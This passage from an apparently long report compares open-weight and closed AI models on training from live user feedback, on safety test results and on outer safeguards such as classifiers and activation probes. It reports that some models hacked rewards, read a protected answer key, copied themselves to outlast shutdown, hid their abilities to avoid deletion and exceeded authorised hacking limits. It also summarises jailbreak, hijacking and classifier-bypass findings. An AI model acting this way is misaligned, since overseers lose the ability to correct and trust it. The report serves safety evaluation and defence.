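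Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and checks the new version for regressions. In live trials of Composer 1.5, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delays fell by 10.3%.

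These improvements are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. They could still add up over many cycles if a company can measure them. If half of all edits previously remained in the code, a 2.28% increase would be about 1.1 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 30,000 independent edits in each group, and few academic projects have that much traffic.

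Live training also gave Composer new ways to cheat. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor found the second problem when it noticed the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

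### What open projects use instead

Academic researchers usually have to simulate repeated rounds of user feedback. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with three rounds of DPO. After each round, the model generates new answers, and a fixed reward model scores them in place of people. The new data comes from the current model but adds no new information about what users want.

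Volunteers are another possible source of conversations. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Nvidia trained the base version of Llama 3 70B on 56,000 conversations from Open Assistant, a volunteer project. The resulting model was weaker than Meta's own post-trained version, probably because the volunteers' answers varied in quality. Nvidia then switched to a set of 100,000 conversations, about 93% of them synthetic.

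The main public record of ordinary use is WildChat, which contains more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that 26.5% of user messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise. Jin, Xu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its answers in response to the feedback, then used DPO to favour the rewrites. In a second method, a reward model ranked several answers using a summary of the user's past preferences. The table compares both methods with versions that ignored this information.

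| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Wins against ChatGPT's answers on WildChat | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| New answers written without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Answers rewritten using feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Answers ranked without user history | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Answers ranked with user history | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

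Most of the improvement did not depend on what users said about the answers or on their history. That information added 3 to 6 points on WildChat, where the judge model also considered each user's preferences, but at most about 1 point on the two standard tests. All four methods used real users' prompts, so the table does not show how much those prompts contributed.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's, so a user's complaint about the original reply might not apply to the new one. They expect a live feedback loop to bring much larger gains than fixed data, but they did not test one. They also found no public dataset of real users working on complex reasoning problems, so they simulated those users.

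User feedback needs heavy filtering. Without filtering, the rewriting method gained only 2.5 points on the WildChat test and 3.3 on the standard ones. *WildReward* (2026), which builds a reward model from WildChat, notes that some users complain when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) took requests from conversations in which users had been dissatisfied and had a stronger model answer them with and without the users' feedback. A reward model preferred the answers written with feedback only 44% of the time.

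Experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues suggest that public votes from Arena have helped mainly with Arena-like tasks. Each public collection also stops at some date. A project can reuse it for years, but cannot ask the same users whether its latest model has fixed their problem.

### Will access to users decide the gap?

In Interconnects AI, Lambert predicts that access to real use will be the first technical area in which closed labs can clearly dominate open-weight developers. He suggests that closed labs could apply reinforcement learning directly to feedback from tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Latent Space reports 7 million users for Codex, up from 2 million in March 2026, and about 2 million for Claude Code in February. If each Codex user had one session a week, Codex would produce about as many sessions each day as WildChat has conversations in total. User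 counts do not show how much of this work the companies train on or how much it improves their models.

Lambert's observations about agents fit the prediction. In an essay from May 2026, quoted by PodRocket, he wrote that no open model had matched the experience of using Opus 4.5 in Claude Code five to six months earlier, and that matching it might take 12 months or more. By then, Kimi K2.6 had passed Opus 4.5 on benchmarks. Training on live sessions could explain the difference, but so could better private environments or better agent software.

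Other evidence suggests that the advantage is not decisive. In February, Lambert himself listed user data among the resources that were giving closed labs only "relatively fine margins". In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the gap had narrowed from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5 months, even though Codex and Claude Code had been growing quickly. This does not refute the prediction, because benchmarks may miss the skills that live use improves, but the effect was not yet large enough to stop open-weight models from narrowing the gap on those benchmarks.

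Some open-weight developers also have large products of their own. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3, and it could use its customers' sessions much as Cursor does. But having customers had not closed the gap by the launch. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* reports that Moonshot's launch post acknowledged a weaker user experience than that of the best closed models. If Moonshot passed some requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, users in those sessions were reacting to Claude's answers, and their reactions would be less useful for correcting Kimi's.

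A developer's access to users depends at least as much on having a product as on keeping its weights closed. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 and used the same model family for its AI characters, but kept users' conversations private. Fully open projects such as Olmo have the least access to users.

Open weights can also give a company with many users a strong starting point. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 by taking the weights of Kimi K2.5 and training them further, with pretraining on code and reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. The model ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Cursor offers it only through its own editor, so the improved weights are not public.

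## Are open-weight models less safe, and does their training explain it?

In US government tests, open-weight models have mostly done worse than the leading closed models at refusing dangerous requests and resisting attacks. But safety covers several behaviours, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The differences between developers are also often larger than the difference between open and closed models. Safety tests measure at least five things:

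- Refusal: how often a model declines a harmful request.
- Over-refusal: how often it also declines harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.
- Jailbreak resistance: whether it still refuses when a user words the request to get around its training.
- Hijacking resistance: whether an agent ignores malicious instructions that, in CAISI's definition, an attacker has inserted into data it may read, such as an email or a website. The agent's user is then the victim.
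- Unprompted misbehaviour: harmful conduct that nobody asked for, such as switching off monitoring to finish a task.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results for DeepSeek's most secure model, the May 2025 version of R1. With a common jailbreak, R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents based on R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents based on US frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

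*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one hijacking task from the full study, the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the US models. It also reports that the US models complied with 5 to 12% of the jailbreak requests. If that range includes gpt-oss, which is open-weight, then an open-weight model resisted jailbreaks about as well as the closed ones did, and open weights alone cannot explain DeepSeek's result.

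CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 in July 2026 were more mixed. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the US models.

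GLM-5.2 did best on hijacking. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on it, using four malicious goals and hiding the instructions in emails, calendar events or documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for stronger attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these better than the other open-weight models did, but not as well as the US closed models. The automated search covered only one malicious goal, so the ranking could differ for others.

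These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training, because CAISI tested the US closed models with their developers' additional safeguards switched on and the open-weight models without any.

### Dangerous tasks without a stated purpose

The safety non-profit SaferAI found a larger difference. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology (knowledge useful for both legitimate research and weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. The two findings are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like the exploit tasks, did not state a malicious purpose.

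Other open-weight models behave similarly. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. AISI found that its own tests of open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but not consistently enough to obstruct testing.

How much these missing refusals matter depends partly on who is asking and whether the model can do what they ask. A company testing its own network needs much the same help as a criminal, and Opus 4.7's refusals would presumably hinder both. Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average.

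### Closed models that did badly

The research group FAR.AI looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests within a field. In its *AI Security Leaderboard*, two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest failure rates among flagship models in July 2026. The leaderboard counts 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, though The Next Web wrote of hundreds. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The cost of breaking the models in the study varied more than a hundredfold.

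*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-weight and closed models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. Because models may have been trained on public benchmarks, the researchers scored only altered versions of each item. Some versions changed the wording or framing of the request, and others placed it in a realistic workplace with documents and earlier messages. The table shows nine of the models, and higher scores are safer.

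| Model | Weights | Altered requests | Workplace scenarios | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 78.3 | 81.1 | 79.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 79.8 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 75.2 | 72.3 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 |
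| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 65.7 | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 |

OpenAI and Google each have an open-weight and a closed model in the table, which helps separate the effect of openness from that of the developer. On average, OpenAI's two models are level and Google's are 1.4 points apart. In both pairs, the closed model is 4 to 6 points ahead in the workplace scenarios and 3 to 4 points behind on the altered requests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is 19 points ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though both are open-weight models from Chinese developers. Models from the French company Mistral have the two lowest scores in the study, 48.0 and 44.8.

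Small differences in these scores mean little. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the sampled items on manipulation did. The ranking also depends on how hard an evaluator attacks the models. Grok 4.5 is in the middle of this table but was among the easiest flagship models for FAR.AI to break.

### Thirteen open-weight models on the same tests

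The widest comparison of open-weight models comes from the American company Reflection, which released its first model, Beam, in November 2026. Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Model Technical Report*, describe three tests that measure different kinds of safety:

- For refusal, contractors wrote 100 conversations in each of 15 categories of harm, about half of them adversarial. A model passes on a harmful request if it refuses or offers a different, safe kind of help.
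- For misuse of agents, a simulated malicious user pursues a harmful goal over up to 15 turns. The scenarios exclude cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.
- For hijacking, Reflection planted one fixed message in the data that an agent reads, in 949 trials per model.

The refusal figures below are averages over the categories, with one category missing for Qwen.

| Model | Developer's region | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmful agent tasks carried out | Hijacking attempts that succeeded |
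|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | West | 88.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Muse Glimmer | West | 85.7% | 18.6% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | West | 84.1% | 47.0% | 32.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | West | 80.6% | 44.1% | 1.2% |
| Inkling 1T | West | 79.1% | 37.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | China | 76.2% | 12.8% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 74.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 72.8% | 9.8% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 72.4% | 23.3% | – |
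| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 70.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 65.3% | 21.0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 55.8% | 13.7% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 46.5% | 52.7% | 17.9% |

Every Western model refused more harmful requests in conversation than every Chinese one. When the models acted as agents, the order was nearly reversed. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and V4.1 Flash carried out the fewest harmful tasks, and planted instructions almost never hijacked them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 84% of harmful requests, but the simulated user got it to take part in nearly half of the harmful tasks, and about a third of the hijacking attempts succeeded. Nemotron's low hijacking rate is partly misleading, because it completed few tasks of any kind in that test.

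Reflection ran these tests itself and included no closed models. It also trained Beam with almost the same pass-or-fail rule it used to score refusals, so Beam's first place in that column is weak evidence. That overlap cannot explain the differences among the other twelve models. A fixed message is an easier test than CAISI's automated search, which adapted its attacks to each model.

Two tests of harmful agent behaviour can rank the same models in opposite orders. In Emmerson and colleagues' workplace scenarios, gpt-oss-120b scored 32 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but in Reflection's test it carried out more than three times as many harmful tasks as DeepSeek. Emmerson and colleagues mostly present one harmful request in a detailed setting, while Reflection's simulated user keeps trying. A model could identify a request as harmful at first and still comply after repeated attempts.

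Beam's over-refusal also depends on the subject. Beam answered 88% of clearly harmless questions on sensitive subjects, but only 71% of those in a permissible grey area. It refused 2.3% of 100,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, where refusal rates for all the models ranged from 1.7% to 4.3%. Its extra caution therefore affects people who ask about sensitive subjects much more than the average user.

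Cautious models refused fewer harmless requests in biology. Abdulhamid and colleagues tested thirteen models on a benchmark with 398 high-risk requests and 144 harmless ones. Muse Glimmer refused 77% of the high-risk requests, Beam 65% and gpt-oss-120b 61%. No other model refused more than 36%, including the Western models Inkling and Nemotron. All thirteen answered at least 97% of the harmless requests.

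Reflection also hired the security firm Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated system, which made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry. A low success rate per attempt is little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

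### Misbehaviour without an attacker

Comparisons of unprompted misbehaviour are rarer. Reflection placed models in 16 simulated jobs. In each job, the model could weaken some control over it, though the task did not require touching that control. Reflection ran each job 20 times and discarded some runs, such as those in which the model recognised that it was being tested. A judge model then rated how seriously the model had misbehaved.

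Beam never resisted shutdown or weakened the monitoring of its work. It tampered with evaluations at a rate of 0.1, by reading a protected answer key after it had worked out the answers. Its rate for unauthorised persistence was 0.3, all from one of three scenarios. In that scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job, and began copying itself elsewhere so that the copy could finish. It typically acknowledged beforehand that this was not allowed.

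Reflection calls these rates low, but if the three persistence scenarios had equal numbers of runs, Beam did this in about 90% of the runs in that scenario. Several other models scored zero there without considering a copy, because they did not detect that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A low rate can therefore result from a failure to detect the problem rather than from good behaviour.

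Two smaller tests also gave mixed results for Beam. When told that advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion, Beam gave wrong answers to hide its abilities often enough for Reflection to study the behaviour, while GLM-5.3-Flash did so too rarely to study. In a hacking exercise run by Gray Swan, Beam stayed within the authorised limits in all five attempts when it could succeed that way, but exceeded them in four of five attempts when it could not.

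Emmerson and colleagues compare open and closed models in a loss-of-control category, which covers deception and power-seeking. Anthropic's models score 75.4, Z.ai's 65.0, OpenAI's 64.4, Google's 52.9 and DeepSeek's 38.8. Z.ai's open-weight models score about the same as OpenAI's, which include the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. But these scores come from benchmark questions and short scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how agents behave when they work independently for long periods.

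### How Reflection trained Beam to refuse

Closed labs publish some of their safety methods but not the data, so outsiders cannot compare the two sides' safety training directly. They can see that open-weight developers use the published methods. Beam's safety training, for example, follows deliberative alignment, a method introduced by OpenAI in which a model learns to reason about a written policy before it answers. Reflection prepared the SFT examples in four steps:

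1. Give a model the safety policy together with a request, and have it write several lines of reasoning with answers.
2. Have a judge model discard answers that help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.
3. Have another model rewrite the remaining reasoning so that it weighs general principles instead of reciting the policy.
4. Train the new model on these examples without showing it the policy, so that it has to reason from what it has learned.

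After each round, Reflection looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers or needless refusals, and added them to the data for the next round. It trained a specialist "teacher" model for safety and alignment, though safety examples made up only 1.6% of that model's final SFT set. In reinforcement learning, safety tasks had a weight of 5%, with five harmful requests for every harmless one. A judge rewarded the teacher for refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones. Reflection then merged this teacher with its agent specialist through multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

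The later stages had opposite effects. Reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the SFT model but reduced answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised answers to harmless ones by 9.9%. Together, the two stages increased refusals of harmful requests by about 3.5% (1.083 × 0.956 ≈ 1.035) and reduced answers to harmless ones by about 1.6%. A developer that measured safety only before distillation would have overestimated how cautious its released model was.

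Model size also mattered. In an early experiment, Reflection kept the data and recipe the same but increased the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters. Over-refusal fell by almost half, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by about 3%. A larger model is apparently better at telling a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. Some of the safety advantage of large closed models could therefore come from their capability rather than better safety data.

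Reflection also tried to limit Beam's knowledge by removing malware code, collections of exploits and similar material from its training data. Beam still did better than the other Western open-weight models on a set of 50 hacking challenges, so the filtering did not prevent it from acquiring the skill. Reflection has not published a version trained without the filter, which would show how much difference the filtering made.

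Fully open recipes can also train models to refuse well. Tülu 3 matched or beat Meta's own versions of Llama 3.1 on safety tests, although its preference training, like Beam's final merge, undid some of the earlier safety gain.

### Has the safety gap changed?

There seems to be no measure of the safety gap over time comparable to the lag on the ECI. CAISI's reports do not provide one, because its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and censorship but not jailbreaks or hijacking, and the tests of GLM-5.2 differed from those of DeepSeek. AISI's series, which begins in 2025, measures cyber capability rather than safety. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models come out, which could eventually provide a trend.

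Reflection's tests offer a partial substitute, because they include older and newer models from the same developers. Refusals rose from 46% with DeepSeek V4 Flash to 70% with V4.1 Flash, while harmful agent tasks fell from 53% to 4% and successful hijackings fell from 18% to none. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also improved on the first two measures compared with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2. By these measures, the open-weight models clearly became safer in 2026, but the tests don't show whether the gap has narrowed because they don't include closed models.

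### Openness, country, effort or policy?

Openness explains little of the difference in the safety behavior developers train into their models. OpenAI's and Google's open-weight models scored about the same as their closed ones, and two closed models were the easiest for FAR.AI to break. A developer's country better predicts refusals in conversation, where Reflection's Western models all did better than the Chinese ones. But country predicts the wrong order for agents, and it doesn't explain Mistral's last place or the difference between Z.ai and DeepSeek.

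Effort probably matters more. DeepSeek's improvement within one product line suggests that an open-weight developer can quickly fix much of the problem when it tries. The human work need not be expensive. Reflection's contractors spent 1,500 hours attacking Beam, which would come to $600,000 in wages even at the $400 an hour that recruiters advertise for lawyers. This estimate excludes the purchased training conversations and computing.

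Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse, and more effort would not change that. GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious requests but helps with exploit development, possibly because its developer chose to judge requests by their stated purpose. Chinese regulation also gives developers different priorities. Graham Webster of Stanford, quoted by The Next Web, notes that it targets political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity or biology.

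CAISI's censorship tests of Kimi K2 Thinking fit Webster's description. The model's Chinese answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, and its English answers with 7%. If post-training caused that difference, Moonshot was able to restrict the model's answers quite selectively. But Chinese-language pretraining text could also have contributed.

Z.ai's next release shows how hard it is to separate effort from policy. The company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. In August, Axios reported that Z.ai had announced a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In Reflection's tests, GLM-5.3 refused more harmful requests than GLM-5.2 in 13 of the 15 categories. Cyberattacks were one of the two exceptions, where refusals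 fell from 72% to 65%. That drop may be due to chance, or Z.ai may have wanted a model that helps security researchers more readily.

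## How much of the safety difference lies outside the model?

Part of the safety advantage of closed models comes from software around them rather than from post-training. Refusals trained into the weights are model-level safeguards, while system-level safeguards are protections outside the weights, such as a classifier that checks each request. In CAISI's safety tests of GLM-5.2, only the US closed models had system-level safeguards.

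### The layers around a hosted model

Anthropic has described the safeguards it places outside the model for Claude Fable 5. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models, check every request. If one detects a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable Claude model answers instead, or the request fails. The cyber safeguards sort requests into those to allow, monitor or block (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers for 30 days and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. For its Opus 5 models, it also considers how much it trusts the user's account, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

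Few of these protections remain once people can download a model.

| Layer | Closed model on its developer's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Active | Active at first, but removable |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Check all traffic | Only if the new operator adds them |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Automatic | Only if the new operator adds it |
| Monitoring | Developer can review use | Developer has no view of use; the operator can keep logs |
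| Account checks and bans | Developer decides who gets access | Developer has no control |
| Patches | Reach all users at once | Reach only those who install them |
| Withdrawal | Possible | Impossible |

Anyone who has the weights can remove the trained refusals. The other safeguards depend on whoever runs the model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a company running GLM-5.2 itself must take over access control, logging and monitoring, which a responsible company can do. A criminal running the model has no reason to add these controls.

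In June 2026, Anthropic used the last two layers in the table. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all users because it could not check their nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Z.ai could not have withdrawn GLM-5.2 from people who had already downloaded it, or made them add such a classifier.

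### CAISI's two configurations

For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off, so that blocked requests would not lower their scores. For the safety tests, it ran GPT-5.5 and three Opus models as the public gets them, including any classifiers for particular subjects. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other open-weight models on its own servers without any added safeguards, as someone who downloaded them might.

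The first set-up is suited to measuring what a model can do, and the second to measuring what the public can get from it. But the two sets of results describe different products. GPT-5.5's results on harmful requests come from the version available to ordinary customers, while its ExploitBench score comes from a version they can't use.

CAISI also did not test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, and it warns that results there could differ, especially for safety.

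### Four cells

To separate the effects of the model and the outer layer, an evaluator would have to test open-weight and closed models both with and without the layer, using the same requests. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a system carries out. CAISI's comparison then splits into two parts:

H(open, bare) − H(closed, protected) = [H(open, bare) − H(closed, bare)] + [H(closed, bare) − H(closed, protected)].

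The first bracket is the difference between the models themselves, including their safety training. The second is the effect of the closed developer's outer layer. The fourth cell, H(open, protected), would show whether a similar layer works equally well around an open-weight model. The table lists the available evidence for each cell.

| | Bare model | With an outer layer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | CAISI's safety tests of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 | SaferAI's test through an API, with unknown protection |
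| Closed | CAISI's capability tests; Anthropic's tests without classifiers | CAISI's safety tests; Anthropic's tests with classifiers |

No published study covers all four cells with the same requests, but CAISI's results allow a rough comparison of the bare models on exploit development. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks in the safety tests. With only their trained refusals active, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 40.7% and 38.1% on the full benchmark, nearly twice GLM-5.2's score. They could not have scored this high if they had refused most of the work. The closed models' trained refusals therefore seem to have done little to prevent exploit development, and any strong protection in the public versions probably comes mainly from the outer layer. However, the benchmark scores don't measure refusal rates, and the closed models may still have refused some tasks.

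The safety difference on CAISI's biology questions and openly malicious cyber requests can't be split this way, because CAISI published no results for the closed models without their outer layer. It could presumably supply those results fairly easily, since it already had access to versions of some of these models without that layer.

The open-weight model with an outer layer is the least understood case. ZURB reports that SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through its API and that the model refused none of the hacking and biology tasks. If the API had an outer layer, that layer did not stop those tasks; otherwise, the test only shows how the model behaves without one.

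Among closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 provide a natural experiment because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and says Fable 5, the public version, offers no such unique offensive ability. By this account, the safeguards alone explain the difference in the hacking help customers can get from the two products.

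### What Anthropic's classifiers add

The clearest figures for an outer layer come from Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which Anthropic trains on artificial examples generated from a list of rules about what is allowed. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

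The 86% figure shows that trained refusals alone may do little to stop a determined user, even in a closed model. It can't be compared directly with CAISI's 94% jailbreak figure for DeepSeek's R1, because the requests and attacks were different. But it shows why comparing R1 with a protected Claude model would reveal little about the two companies' safety training.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of Anthropic's system checked requests and answers separately, which attackers could exploit. Its replacement, an "exchange classifier", checks each answer together with the request that led to it. The new classifier was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

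The team reduced the compute needed by using two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only leads to a second check. It uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, so it accounts for (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/10), or about 77%, of the total.

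The latest version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the language model calculates anyway as it writes:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b),

where a is a list of the model's internal activations at one token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The training procedure averages w · a + b over several neighbouring tokens, so one unusual token cannot raise the alarm by itself. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

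Red-teamers, people paid to attack each version, tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions. In the table, the first-generation system has a cost of 100, and the other costs are calculated from the ratios in their paper.

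| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | About 28 |
| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | Under 4 |

The fall in cost is much more certain than the gain in robustness. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about four high-risk vulnerabilities, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. The team also changed the questions and rewards between some tests. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version of the two-stage system that had no probes, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

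Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, but scored 32% and 49% with two such attacks applied to the questions. An outer layer can therefore reduce the harm from an attack it fails to block, though some attacks degrade the answers less than others.

Over a month of ordinary traffic, the latest system flagged 0.05% of requests and added about 1% to computing costs. These low figures apply to classifiers with a narrow target. Fable 5's safeguards cover much more of cybersecurity and biology and affect many more users. Early Anthropic data cited by Tech Jacks Solutions showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in August, but drug developers and other professional biologists still could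 not use the model for much of their work.

### Open classifiers

These methods do not require closed weights. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can read its activations and train a probe, which a customer of a closed model's API cannot do. It is less clear that a probe would add much. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that monitors had no advantage over the models' own behaviour when both produced the same number of false alarms. The models refused nearly all the standard harmful requests used to train the monitors, so the monitors could hardly learn to tell harm from refusal. Anthropic trained its probe on different data and combines it with a separate classifier, so its better results do not contradict this finding.

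Hosts can also use ready-made open classifiers. Their developers usually report an F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Meta's Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, shows how much the score depends on the test. In *RealGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival system, it scores 98.9% on HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, but only 54.0% on ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations. Its weighted average over six tests is 68.8%.

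Mistral's safety model Shieldstral, released in August 2026, follows rules that the host writes in plain language. It has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single 16 GB graphics chip, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). GMagazine's *Mistral AI Releases Shieldstral 1.0 3B* reports an F1 score of 84.9% on text, equal to that of a model with 20 billion parameters. The same article lists disguised requests and long documents among its weak points, and a jailbreaker may well disguise a request. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports that Shieldstral did worse than two models that reason before they answer when tested on rules it was not trained on.

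OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model that applies a host's written rules. The smaller of its two versions fits on a chip with 16 GB of memory. TechInformed reports that both versions were more accurate than GPT-5's reasoning model on OpenAI's internal test of applying several policies. But a conventional classifier trained on many labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, and reasoning about every request may be too slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for hosts that have few training examples and can tolerate a delay.

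None of these figures is comparable with Anthropic's reduction from 86% to 4.4%, because an F1 score measures how well a classifier sorts a fixed set of texts. It does not measure how often an attacker would still get useful help from GLM-5.2 with Shieldstral in front of it, or how many ordinary users would have their requests blocked. Someone would have to test the complete system to fill the fourth cell.

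### Safeguards in capability scores

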